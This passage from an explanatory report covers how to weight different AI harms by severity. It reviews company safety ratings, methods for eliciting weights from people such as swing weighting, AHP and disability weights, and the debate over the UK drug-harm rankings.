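| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |

Anthropic comes first because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19 per cent, with the rest split equally among the other three dimensions, OpenAI would lead. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, would fall behind Meta if governance counted for less than about 14 per cent. SaferAI, which produced the evaluation, discloses that it helped G42 write its safety policy.

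Stelling and colleagues publish their weights and explain all 780 scores, so a critic can redo the calculation. They give much less justification for the weights. Weighting the four dimensions equally is a reasonable default, but a company could have excellent committees and still do little to stop a dangerous model from leaking.

What evaluators measure can matter more than the weights. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to their focus on written commitments, since other raters also consider safety research and published reports on models. They also found that no company publishes severity or probability scores for the risks it models, so outsiders cannot compare the companies' priorities.

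### Severity weighting or a spread of topics

The argument for weighting research by severity is that harms can differ by orders of magnitude and money is limited. Dividing $10 million evenly among the 105 areas in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would give each about $95,000, so the mathematics of training would get as much as tests for biological weapons.

The case against weighting by severity is strongest when severity is largely unknown. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differ sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes are. When estimates vary this much, the most extreme one can determine the result. In the example of missed diagnoses, suppose a funder sees a 1 per cent chance that the right weight is 1 million. That possibility alone adds 10,000 to the expected weight and makes the next $1 million spent on them worth at least 100,000, against 4,000 for wrongful rejections.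 The funding decision then depends on a guess that the funder considers 99 per cent likely to be wrong. But the funder can't simply ignore that guess, because some AI risks may be that severe.

Because of diminishing returns, even a funder who accepts severity weights has reason to split money between problems. Suppose the funder thinks that weights of 50 and 500 are equally likely, for an average of 275. The next $1 million is then worth 2,750 if spent on missed diagnoses and 4,000 if spent on wrongful rejections, so the funder should start with rejections. But if each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, the value of an extra million falls as spending rises. Once spending on rejections reaches about $14.5 million, an extra million is worth the same on either problem, and the funder should divide any further money between them.

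A sensible compromise is to allocate most of a research budget by severity and reserve some for harms of unknown severity, starting with studies that could reduce that uncertainty. The experts O'Brien and colleagues surveyed seem to have had similar priorities, since six of their top ten areas concern better tests of dangerous abilities.

Benchmark designers don't have to divide a budget, so they can publish results for each category and let users apply their own weights. A hospital and a bank would probably choose different weights. If designers also publish a single overall grade, they should state how much each category counts and why.

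## How can weights be drawn from human judgement?

A hospital that wants to apply its own weights to a benchmark's categories first has to find out what those weights are. Few people could say offhand how many wrongful job rejections are as bad as one missed diagnosis. Researchers in decision analysis, health economics and psychology have devised easier questions, and ways of calculating weights from the answers. The resulting weights can depend on which questions are asked. Such methods have a long history in health care, and Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* that different ways of eliciting quality-of-life weights can give inconsistent values.

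### The additive model

Most of these methods supply weights for an additive model, in which total harm H is the sum of each harm's score multiplied by its weight:

H = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the score for the first kind of harm, usually from 0 to 100, and w₁ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. Dodgson, Spackman and colleagues (2009) explain the model in *Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual on multicriteria decision analysis. Multicriteria decision analysis means scoring options on several criteria, weighting the criteria and adding up the weighted scores.

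The sum makes sense only if people can judge how bad one harm is without knowing the level of the others. Dodgson and colleagues call this mutual preference independence and illustrate it with a restaurant meal. Most diners choose a main course without looking at the wine list, but their choice of wine may depend on the main course. The severity of one harm can depend on another in the same way. Being wrongly rejected for a job is worse for someone who has no unemployment benefit, so if AI errors also cut off thousands of people's benefits, each wrongful rejection may deserve more weight than a model with fixed weights allows.

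The model still works when harms merely occur together. Leaked records and identity fraud may rise and fall together, because criminals use the records, but a rater can still judge how bad $1 million of fraud is without knowing how many records leaked. However, if the rater thinks leaks are bad mainly because they lead to fraud, and the model has a separate term for fraud, the same loss enters the total twice.

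Adding up harms also implies that enough of a mild harm outweighs any amount of a grave one. If good results elsewhere can't make up for a bad result on one criterion, Dodgson and colleagues suggest rejecting options with that result and applying the sum to the rest. A regulator could likewise set a limit on deaths before adding up anything else.

*AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI harms, ranks harms by severity instead of summing them, because the "distance" between psychological, financial and physical harms may have no meaningful measure. Ordinal ratings are easier to obtain, but they don't help someone who has to divide a budget between many lesser harms and one greater one.

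### Direct rating

The simplest method is to ask people to rate how bad each harm is on a scale from 0 to 100. Dividing each rating by the sum of all the ratings gives that harm's weight. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* treats direct rating as the simpler option for scoring. For projects that need rigour, it recommends value functions, which convert a measured amount into a score.

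Ratings can serve as weights only if they form a ratio scale, where a harm rated 80 is twice as bad as one rated 40. People can easily pick those numbers without meaning that. They may also use the scale differently from one another, so Dodgson and colleagues propose giving them examples with suggested scores. Dodgson and colleagues also warn that the people who know most about a subject may have a stake in the result.

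Small changes in a description can move a rating. In *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* (King, Harper and colleagues, 2018), 1,592 people rated 36 health conditions on a slider from 0 (worst possible health) to 100 (best). For each condition, one group read a description that mentioned a psychological, social or family consequence, and the other read one that did not. The extra information lowered ratings by only 0.78 points on average, but it lowered the rating for moderate long-term brain injury by 9.1 points and raised the rating for kidney failure treated with dialysis by 5.2. A survey designer who mentions the distress of deepfake victims but not that of rejected job applicants could therefore shift the weights unintentionally.

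### Swing weighting

Asking how important a harm is leaves out how much the options being compared differ in that harm. Dodgson and colleagues describe someone who considers price important when buying a car. If the five cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, price should barely affect the choice, but if they differ by £2,000 it may deserve a large weight.

In swing weighting, each rater compares a change from the bottom to the top of one scale with the same change on another, so the question specifies the amounts being compared. Nutt, King and Phillips (2010), in *Drug harms in the UK*, asked their panel how big the difference in harm was and how much the panel cared about that difference. The first question is mostly factual, and the second calls for a value judgement.

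Suppose a regulator is weighing three harms from AI: missed diagnoses, wrongful job rejections, and fraud by criminals who clone a relative's voice. The regulator decides that going from 0 to 100 missed diagnoses a year is the worst of the three changes and rates it 100. Going from 0 to 10,000 wrongful rejections seems 60 per cent as bad, so the regulator rates it 60, and going from $0 to $50 million in fraud gets 30 on the same scale. Dividing each rating by the total of 190 gives the weights.

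Suppose new evidence shows that AI could cause at most 5,000 wrongful rejections a year. If every rejection counts the same, the smaller swing is half as bad as the original, so its rating falls from 60 to 30 and the total falls to 160.

| Harm | Range | Rating | Weight | New range | New rating | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed diagnoses | 0 to 100 | 100 | 0.53 | 0 to 100 | 100 | 0.63 |
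| Wrongful job rejections | 0 to 10,000 | 60 | 0.32 | 0 to 5,000 | 30 | 0.19 |
| Voice-cloning fraud | $0 to $50M | 30 | 0.16 | $0 to $50M | 30 | 0.19 |

The weight for rejections has dropped from 0.32 to 0.19, although the regulator still thinks each rejection is as bad as before. With either set of weights, one missed diagnosis counts as much as about 167 wrongful rejections or $1.7 million of fraud. The weights changed because each one applies to the whole range of a harm, and the range for rejections is now shorter.

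Someone who updated the range but kept the old weights could reverse a decision. Suppose inspection plan A would leave 20 missed diagnoses, 4,000 wrongful rejections and $10 million of fraud a year, while plan B would leave 50, 1,000 and $5 million. With the original ranges and weights, the harm totals 26.3 for A and 31.1 for B, so B is worse. With the new ranges and new weights, the totals are 31.3 for A and 36.9 for B, so B is still worse. But with the new ranges and old weights, they are 38.9 for A and 34.2 for B, which makes A look worse.

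People can't say how important fairness is compared with safety until they know how much of each harm is being compared. A person who cares about safety above almost everything else could still give fairness the larger weight if the choice is between 10,000 discriminatory rejections and one sprained wrist.

Swing weighting fails when raters ignore the ranges and rely on a general sense of what matters. A facilitator can test for this by halving a range and asking again. The rating should fall, though not necessarily by half, since a rater may think the first 5,000 rejections matter more than the next 5,000. Very long ranges are also a problem. If one scale runs from 0 to a million deaths, the other harms get weights close to zero, and people are unlikely to judge such small fractions well.

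### The analytic hierarchy process

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s, derives weights from comparisons between pairs of criteria. For each pair, a rater says which criterion is more important and by how much, from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). With n criteria there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a rater must make 45 comparisons to weight ten harms.

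Suppose a rater scores missed diagnoses 5 against wrongful rejections and 9 against fraud, and wrongful rejections 3 against fraud. Each harm then has a row of three numbers, made up of a 1 for itself and its scores against the other two harms. If it is the less important harm in a pair, its score is the reciprocal of the other's. A simple way to get weights is to take the geometric mean of each row (here the cube root of the product) and divide each mean by the sum of all three.

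| | Diagnoses | Rejections | Fraud | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 1 | 5 | 9 | 3.56 | 0.75 |
| Rejections | 1/5 | 1 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Fraud | 1/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Saaty's own method uses matrix algebra to get almost the same weights. It also yields a number, λ, that equals the number of criteria, n, if the rater's answers are perfectly consistent and exceeds n if they are not. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1). Dividing it by the average index for random answers, about 0.58 for three criteria, gives the consistency ratio. Users normally ask a rater to reconsider if the ratio is above 0.1. In this example λ is 3.03 and the ratio is 0.025, well below that threshold. If the rater had instead scored fraud 2 against missed diagnoses, contradicting the other two answers, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

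Even the small inconsistency in the example comes from the scale, because scores of 5 and 3 imply that missed diagnoses should score 15 against fraud, but the scale stops at 9. Dodgson and colleagues list this among several objections. No theory justifies matching a phrase such as "strongly more important" to the number 5. Adding an option can change the order of the existing ones. Raters also compare criteria before anyone has set the ranges, so they are answering the unanswerable question about fairness and safety. A low consistency ratio does not fix that, because a rater can be perfectly consistent about importance in the abstract.

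### Choosing the worse harm

Many people find it easier to say which of two harms is worse than to say by how much. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns such choices into numbers. It gives each harm a strength and assumes that a person will pick harm A as worse than harm B with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are the strengths of A and B.

If 80 of 100 people say that a missed diagnosis is worse than a wrongful rejection, the estimated ratio of their strengths is 80 to 20, or 4. If 80 per cent also say that a wrongful rejection is worse than a leaked record, the model implies a ratio of 16 between a missed diagnosis and a leaked record. About 94 per cent of people should then pick the missed diagnosis over the leaked record, and researchers can check this with a survey. With many harms, a computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices.

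These strengths measure how reliably people judge one harm to be worse than another. Nearly everyone would say that losing $1,100 is worse than losing $1,000. If 99 per cent did, the model would give the larger loss 99 times the strength of the smaller one, although it is only a tenth bigger. They give a good ordering, but researchers need other evidence of how much worse one harm is than another before they can use the strengths as severity weights.

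Best-worst scaling gets more information from each question. A respondent sees a short list of harms and picks the worst and the least bad. With four harms, these two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. The simplest scoring method takes the number of times people pick a harm as the worst, subtracts the number of times they pick it as the least bad, and divides the result by the number of times it appears. The scores are relative to the list, so the worst harm on a list of trivial ones would score high but would score low on a list of disasters.

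### Person trade-offs

In a person trade-off, people state the exchange rate between two harms directly. For example, they might be asked how many wrongful rejections a programme would have to prevent to do as much good as one that prevents 100 missed diagnoses. An answer of 20,000 implies that they consider one missed diagnosis as bad as 200 wrongful rejections. Health researchers usually compare illness with death. If people judge that preventing 4,000 cases of a lifelong condition is as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, each case counts as 0.25 of a death.

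Only this method involves asking people directly for the number a ranking needs, but they find the question hard to answer. Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (*Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, 2015) tested a version of it on the public in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Respondents chose between a programme that prevented 1,000 rapid deaths and one that prevented between 1,500 and 10,000 cases of a lifelong illness. Someone who thinks a case is 0.3 times as bad as a death should choose the first programme at 1,500 cases and the second at 10,000. Yet raising the number from 1,500 to 10,000 increased the share choosing the second programme by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated. The answers also varied little between mild and severe illnesses. Haagsma and colleagues note that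 this pattern is consistent with many respondents answering at random.

Some versions of the question are offensive as well as difficult. Turner and colleagues describe one that compares extending healthy people's lives with extending the lives of people who have a disabling condition. Anyone who prefers the first implies that a disabled person's life is worth less.

### Disability weights

The Global Burden of Disease study is the largest attempt to draw severity weights from human judgement. It estimates how much health people lose to each disease and injury. To do this, it multiplies the years people live with illness by a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (equivalent to death), then adds the years of life lost to early death. A weight of 0.05 means that 20 years with a condition count as much as one year of life lost.

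*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that the first large set of weights, from 1996, came from a panel of ten health experts and covered 483 health states. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* recounts that the panel used person trade-offs for 22 conditions and placed the rest by analogy, and that most members came from rich countries. Critics objected that people in poorer countries, who bore much of the disease, had no say.

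*Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the public instead. It covered 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 people from 167 countries through an open website. Respondents read short descriptions of two people, which did not name any disease, and chose the healthier person. The researchers fitted a probit model, which is similar to Bradley-Terry but uses a normal curve, to nearly 380,000 of these choices. This placed 220 health states in order along a line, but the line had no fixed points for full health and death.

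Salomon and colleagues supplied those points by asking some respondents, for 30 of the states, to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent illness. They then worked out how positions on the line corresponded to the answers and converted all 220 states' positions into weights. Acute schizophrenia had the highest weight, 0.76, and mild anaemia had one of the lowest, 0.005. Results from each survey correlated at 0.9 or more with the pooled results, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. The researchers took this as strong evidence that people in different cultures judge health losses similarly.

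However, only the web survey included the questions about death, and 93 per cent of its participants had higher education. The villagers in Bangladesh and Tanzania helped to decide which conditions are worse than others, but not how bad any condition is compared with dying. Later studies have struggled to make that comparison themselves. Haagsma and colleagues found their own trade-off answers too noisy to use and fitted their results to the global weights. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* did much the same, so both sets of weights depend on how the global study compared illness with death. *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (Ock, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) instead added "full health" and "being dead" to the list of states that people compared. This avoids the trade-off questions but has the same problem as the example of the two sums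 of money. If almost everyone prefers a mild illness to death, their choices reveal little about how much worse death is.

The wording of the descriptions had large effects. Critics had found some of them incomplete, so the European surveys used amended versions which, for example, added incontinence to the description of spinal cord injury.

| Health state | Global study | European surveys | Description amended? |
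|---|---|---|---|
| Severe multiple sclerosis | 0.707 | 0.677 | No |
| Chronic back pain with leg pain | 0.374 | 0.395 | No |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.298 | Yes |
| Profound hearing loss | 0.031 | 0.235 | Yes |

Of the 172 states with unchanged descriptions, 82 per cent had European weights within the global study's margin of error. The sixfold and sevenfold increases in the last two rows are therefore probably due more to the new wording than to European attitudes.

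Critics also dispute what the weights measure. Asking who is "healthier" leaves out much of what makes a condition bad to live with. Turner and colleagues report critics' argument that this gives too little weight to conditions such as blindness, because a blind person may be in good health. The narrow question may also explain why the public rated profound intellectual disability (0.157) as less severe than chronic back pain. Salomon and colleagues chose it because they thought it reasonable to expect more agreement about health than about welfare, which depends on factors such as insurance and family support.

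The correlations also overstate the agreement, because they would be perfect even if every weight in one country were exactly double the weight elsewhere. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, a survey of 37,318 people, found a high correlation with the global weights, yet the weights for 55 of 226 health states differed by more than a factor of two. *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues, 2016) surveyed a poor community in Cape Town and also found weights that differed significantly from the global set. The 2021 edition of the global study still used weights from the public surveys, as *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* describes.

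A similar survey of AI harms would need a question that covers deaths, lost jobs and leaked records. The obvious one is "Who is worse off?", but Salomon and his co-authors expected less agreement on that broader question about welfare.

### Group procedures

When a small panel sets the weights, its members influence one another. One way to manage this is a Delphi study, such as the one Saeri and colleagues ran on AI risks, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others'. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. But people may still move towards the middle just because it is the middle, so a narrower spread of answers in the last round is weak evidence that the panel has learned anything.

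The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest one and a best guess. The group then sees all the answers without names and discusses them, mainly to share evidence and find where members have read the question differently. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The discussion is useful for severity because people can read the same scale quite differently, as the two reviewers on the AI Incident Tracker did.

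Swing weighting usually takes place face to face. Dodgson and colleagues recommend that group members write down their ratings before any discussion, that the facilitator display the spread, and that those with extreme ratings explain their reasons. A smaller group, often the most senior people or the decision maker, then sets the final weight. This keeps responsibility with whoever must answer for the decision, but the weight can end up being one person's judgement. If the group can't agree, Dodgson and colleagues advise keeping two or more sets of weights, since people may agree on an option without agreeing on the weights.

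Cooke's classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, gives some experts more influence than others. It first tests them on questions in their field to which the organisers know the answers, or soon will. For each one, an expert gives a low value with a 5 per cent chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value with a 5 per cent chance of being too low. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high value.

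The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1 scores 1, while one whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores about 0.006. A second score rewards precision, because an expert could otherwise pass by giving uselessly wide ranges. The model multiplies the two scores to set each expert's influence on the questions that matter, and it can exclude anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

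Testing experts on questions with known answers suits estimates of likelihood and damage. Organisers could ask how many data breaches regulators recorded last year, or how often a diagnostic tool missed tumours in a recent trial, before asking the experts to forecast either figure.

### Checking judgements that have no right answer on file

The same test cannot work for severity weights. To score an expert on whether a missed diagnosis is as bad as 50 wrongful rejections or 500, the organisers would need to know the correct number, and no record or later event will reveal it. Some philosophers believe such questions have true answers, but they have no agreed way of finding them. Using an earlier panel's weights as the answer key would reward experts for agreeing with that panel.

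A high score on factual questions doesn't solve the problem either. A doctor who accurately predicts how many patients will die from missed tumours should have more influence over that forecast, but that doesn't mean the doctor's view of how a death compares with years of unemployment should count for more than a job applicant's.

In the lecture *An MCDA framework for evaluating and appraising government policy for psychoactive drugs*, Phillips (2017) argued that group judgements are reliable and valid if the criteria are clear, the members have different perspectives and review one another's views face to face, and the facilitator is competent. Reliability can be tested by checking whether a second panel gives similar answers. Validity is harder to establish for the value part of a judgement, because two panels can share a bias.

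Organisers can still check whether an answer expresses a considered judgement. A person's answers should be consistent with each other, so someone who equates one missed diagnosis with 100 wrongful rejections, and one wrongful rejection with 10 leaked records, should equate one missed diagnosis with 1,000 leaked records. Answers should also change when the amounts in the question change, but in the European trade-off survey they barely did.

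Another check is whether people give the same answer twice. When Haagsma and colleagues showed some respondents the same pair of conditions at the beginning and end of the survey, about 75 per cent made the same choice both times, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This would happen if half the respondents had a fixed view and the other half guessed both times. Averages over thousands of people can still be steady because random errors cancel out, but the weights that one person gives on a single day deserve less trust.

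Respondents' understanding is the easiest thing to check, but it is also the most easily neglected. King and colleagues spread five dummy questions through their survey, some of which told people to set the slider to a given number. Of 3,012 respondents, they excluded 553 for getting at least one wrong and another 662 for finishing in under four minutes. Without those checks, more than a third of the ratings would have come from people who had given little sign of reading the questions.

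A person can pass all of these checks and still hold weights that most others would reject, such as treating harm to a foreigner as a tenth as bad as the same harm to a compatriot. The checks don't determine whose values should count, but organisers can at least separate that question from the factual ones. They can ask calibrated experts to estimate how many people an AI system will harm and in what way, then ask a wider group, including people at risk, to weight those harms.

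## What does the dispute over drug-harm weights show?

In Britain, a single panel of drug experts both estimated the harms of drugs and weighted them. The panel published explicit weights for harms as different as overdose deaths, family breakdown and deforestation abroad, and critics attacked the result in detail. Most of their objections apply equally to people who rank AI harms.

### Sixteen kinds of harm in one score

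In late 2009 the UK's Home Secretary dismissed David Nutt, a government drugs adviser, over Nutt's views on how harmful different drugs are, according to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, as Dubljević recounts in *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* (2018). In June 2010 committee members and two outside specialists met for a day and scored 20 drugs on 16 criteria. Nine of the criteria cover harm to users, such as death, dependence and job loss, and the other seven cover harm to others, such as injury, crime and economic cost.

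On each criterion, the panel scored the most harmful drug 100 and no harm 0. It then set the weights by swing weighting, giving harm to users 46 points out of 100 and harm to others 54. The table shows the three drugs with the highest totals. Its last two columns divide the part-score for users by 0.46 and the part-score for others by 0.54, which removes the weighting between the two groups and puts each score on a scale of 0 to 100.

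| Drug | Users (part-score) | Others (part-score) | Total | Users, out of 100 | Others, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 56.5 | 85.2 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 73.9 | 38.9 |
| Crack cocaine | 37 | 17 | 54 | 80.4 | 31.5 |

The totals had almost no correlation (0.04) with the drugs' legal classes in the UK. Nutt and colleagues concluded that the classes have little to do with the evidence of harm.

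Nutt and colleagues could check some of the panel's scores against outside data. For five drugs, the lethality scores correlated with death statistics at 0.98 or higher, and the dependence scores correlated with a US survey at 0.95. The correlation with a published measure of toxicity, covering 12 drugs, was weaker (0.66). But they acknowledge that the weights "cannot be cross-validated with objective data".

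### How far the weights must move

What they could test was whether alcohol's first place depended on the weights. Suppose harm to users gets a weight of w and harm to others gets 1 − w. The totals are then:

- alcohol: 56.5w + 85.2(1 − w)
- crack: 80.4w + 31.5(1 − w)

Alcohol and crack cocaine score equally when w, the weight on harm to users, is about 0.69, and heroin does not overtake alcohol until w reaches 0.73. Alcohol therefore ranks first whenever w is below about 0.69, which agrees with Nutt and colleagues' figure of nearly 70 per cent.

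Raising the weight on harm to users from 0.46 to 0.69 is a smaller change than it sounds when expressed as an exchange rate. At 0.46, a point of harm to users counts 0.85 times as much as a point of harm to others, and at 0.69 it counts about 2.2 times as much. Someone who gave harm to users 2.6 times as much weight, relative to harm to others, as the panel did would put crack first. The Japanese survey of illnesses found many disagreements of roughly that size.

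Changing the weight on one criterion at a time had less effect. Heroin would displace alcohol in first place only if the weight on one of the two criteria for users' deaths rose by more than 15 points, from 5.1 or 6.4. Tobacco would come first only if the weight on direct damage to users' health rose from about 4 points to more than 70. Nutt and colleagues call the model "very stable". That is fair for single criteria, but the value judgement people are most likely to disagree on is how to balance harm to users against harm to everyone else.

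### What agreement between panels proves

Researchers have since repeated the exercise in several countries. Bonomo, Norman and colleagues convened 25 experts for *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019). In *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (2025), Broman, Davis and colleagues report the scores of 17 experts who met in Ohio in July 2024. In *Drug harms in Canada* (2026), Crépault, Russell and colleagues describe a panel of 20 that met in Toronto four months later.

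| Drug | UK, 2010 | Australia, 2018 | US, 2024 | Canada, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 72 | 77 | 73 | 79 |
| Methamphetamine | 33 | 66 | 84 | 19 |
| Tobacco | 26 | 32 | 35 | 45 |

Alcohol ranked first everywhere except in the US, where it ranked fifth, behind fentanyl (90), methamphetamine, crack and heroin. Fentanyl would lead the US list even if harm to users had zero weight. The US and UK lists have different drugs at the top, although Broman and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between the two sets of totals. They take such figures as evidence that the findings are valid, but most readers will act on the top of the list.

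The panels were not independent either. Lawrence Phillips, a co-author of the UK study, facilitated the US and Canadian meetings, and Nutt helped facilitate the Australian one. A European panel's totals correlated at 0.99 with the UK's. Rogeberg, Bergsvik and colleagues note in *A new approach to formulating and appraising drug policy* that this panel set all the weights afresh but only partly rescored the UK model. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) reviewed five rankings from 2007 to 2023 and found that one senior author had taken part in all of them. They think this probably contributed to the rankings' consistency.

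Experts outside this circle partly agree. In *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, Bonnet, Specka and colleagues (2020) surveyed German addiction specialists by questionnaire and also found alcohol among the most harmful substances, but it ranked fourth, behind crack, methamphetamine and heroin.

Agreement of this kind shows that people with similar training reach similar totals when they use nearly the same criteria, not that anyone else shares their weights. Experts can also share gaps in their knowledge. Dubljević suggests that an early UK panel rated khat, a stimulant leaf chewed mainly in East Africa and Yemen, as the least harmful drug because its members had little experience of the damage khat does. A panel on AI harms could likewise underrate a harm that mostly affects people unlike its members.

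A language model is no substitute for an independent panel. Näslund and colleagues asked 110 Swedish medical students and ChatGPT to rate how much drugs harm their users. The panels had ranked alcohol fourth on that measure, while ChatGPT ranked it fifth and the students ranked it tenth. ChatGPT may have come closer to the panels because its training data contained their published results, in which case its answers add nothing to those results.

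### Harm per user and harm to society

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) give the fullest criticism of the UK study in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*. They distinguish harm per use from total harm, which is roughly harm per use multiplied by the amount of use. Cyanide is far more dangerous to swallow than alcohol, but alcohol does far more damage to society.

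The UK panel scored harm to users per person and most harm to others as a national total, then added the two, so the combined score measures neither harm per person nor total national harm. Tobacco scored 26 and GHB, a sedative party drug, scored 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only 50,000 GHB users. The panel judged the two drugs about equally harmful to each user, so having 170 times as many users barely affected tobacco's score for harm to users, which made up the larger part of its total.

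The mixture also affects the weights. The panel gave economic cost 12.8 points and a drug's lethality 5.1. To set those weights, its members had to compare the costliest drug's cost to the whole country with how close the deadliest drug's normal dose is to a fatal one. It is hard to see how anyone could make that comparison in a considered way.

Later panels tried to correct this fault. Bonomo and colleagues ran a second analysis in which they multiplied each score for harm to users by the share of Australians who used the drug, and adjusted the weights to match. Alcohol stayed first, but cannabis rose from 13th place to fourth, and fentanyl and similar drugs fell from fourth to 17th. These results still depended on whom the researchers counted as users. They counted only risky drinkers for alcohol but anyone who had used cannabis in the past year, which probably made cannabis look worse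 by comparison.

Crépault and colleagues took the number of users into account on every criterion from the start. This may explain much of the gap between methamphetamine's score of 19 in Canada and 84 in the US, although drug use in the two countries also differs. The US panel was supposed to consider the number of users too. Phillips told its members that earlier panels had considered both the harm to each person and the number of people affected. However, the Australian panel's definition of harm to users had expressly excluded the number of people. The US and Australian totals correlate at 0.89 even though the panels' definitions differ.

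### Whose values, and do the harms add up?

Caulkins and colleagues argue that combining different kinds of harm into one number requires a value judgement, however good the evidence on each kind, and that the public has no reason to assume scientists share its values. They note that the UK panel gave a drug's direct lethality 80 per cent of the weight of other drug-related deaths, and they call this a statement about value, not about numbers of deaths.

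The panel's swing-weighting question mixed toxicology with ethics, which makes the weight harder to challenge. A critic who would have chosen 50 per cent cannot tell which of them the disagreement is about. Broman and colleagues accept that weights are purely a matter of judgement and recommend consulting the public about them. Three of their 17 experts had recovered from drug problems, but all three were professionals and may see the harms differently from people who use drugs now.

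Caulkins and colleagues also object to adding up the criteria, because some of them interact. They argue that a substance that is addictive but otherwise harmless would be like water, and a dangerous one with no appeal would be like arsenic. Neither is much of a problem, but a drug that is both harmful and addictive is a serious one. The UK model gives dependence a weight of 5.7, so an otherwise harmless substance with the maximum score for dependence would total 5.7, about the same as magic mushrooms.

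The properties of AI systems interact in a similar way. Skill at hacking is more dangerous in an agent that can act without supervision, so a sum that gives each property a fixed weight will understate the danger of having both.

### A ranking of drugs is not a ranking of policies

For regulators, the most important objection is that governments choose between policies, and even perfect scores would only compare drugs. Alcohol's score of 72 would help someone who could eliminate all the harms of one drug and had to choose which. A ban doesn't eliminate a drug's harms, so a person can consistently accept the whole UK analysis and still oppose prohibition.

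A drug's harms also depend on whether it is legal. Crude illegal methamphetamine laboratories pollute their surroundings, and this would stop if production were legal. A ban also reduces use, so an illegal drug may do little total harm because it is illegal. For these reasons, Caulkins and colleagues argue that a correlation like 0.04 does not show that the law is flawed. They add that decisions about different drugs depend on one another. For instance, a rule that banned every drug scoring above 40 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which people can easily make crack.

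Nutt replied in "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress, he granted that the model was imperfect but considered it "good enough to be useful", and noted that politicians already reduce each drug's harms to a single point when they put it in a legal class. Two Canadian researchers, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, supported him, arguing that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, so even a flawed scale would be a great advance. Caulkins and colleagues answered that if the public has trouble with scales with several dimensions, this is a hurdle to overcome.

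Nutt's reply is partly convincing, because a law with three classes does impose a single order on drugs, and an explicit order is easier to correct than an unexplained one. But the reply doesn't justify adding harm per person to national totals, which the panel could have avoided, or help a minister decide what to do about alcohol.

Nutt and Phillips later took part in a study by Rogeberg and colleagues that addressed this last point. Experts compared four policies for alcohol and for cannabis: absolute prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market. They scored each policy on 27 criteria, including users' health, criminal markets, personal liberty and state revenue. State control came first for both drugs. For alcohol it scored 76, against 51 for decriminalisation, 43 for a free market and 41 for prohibition. The experts therefore ranked prohibition last for alcohol, the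 drug that most panels consider the most harmful.

The result depended on the weights, but only large changes to them would have altered it. For alcohol, prohibition would have come first if the panel had roughly tripled the weight on health, from 28 to 80, and a free market would have come first if it had quadrupled the weight on crime. The panel had also assessed alcohol at an earlier meeting, before revising the criteria and the policies. State control came first then too, with a score of 77, although prohibition and a free market were in the opposite order.

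Rogeberg and colleagues concede that the outcome may reflect who took part, and the participants included staff of organisations that work on drug law reform. They also admit that their scores mix predictions with values. As a remedy, they propose that experts first write down what each policy would probably do, and that groups with different interests then judge and weight those consequences.

### A table of harms for AI systems

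Caulkins and colleagues would replace the single score with a "harm matrix" (unrelated to a risk matrix), a table with a column for each kind of harm. Each drug would have at least two rows, one for its harms under present policy and one for its likely harms under a different policy. The table below applies the idea to two AI systems, using invented figures for one year.

| System and policy | People assessed | Missed tumours | Wrongful job rejections | Leaked records |
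|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tool, present rules | 200,000 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Tumour tool banned, doctors read scans alone | 200,000 | 160 | 0 | 500 |
| Hiring program, present rules | 1,000,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 0 |
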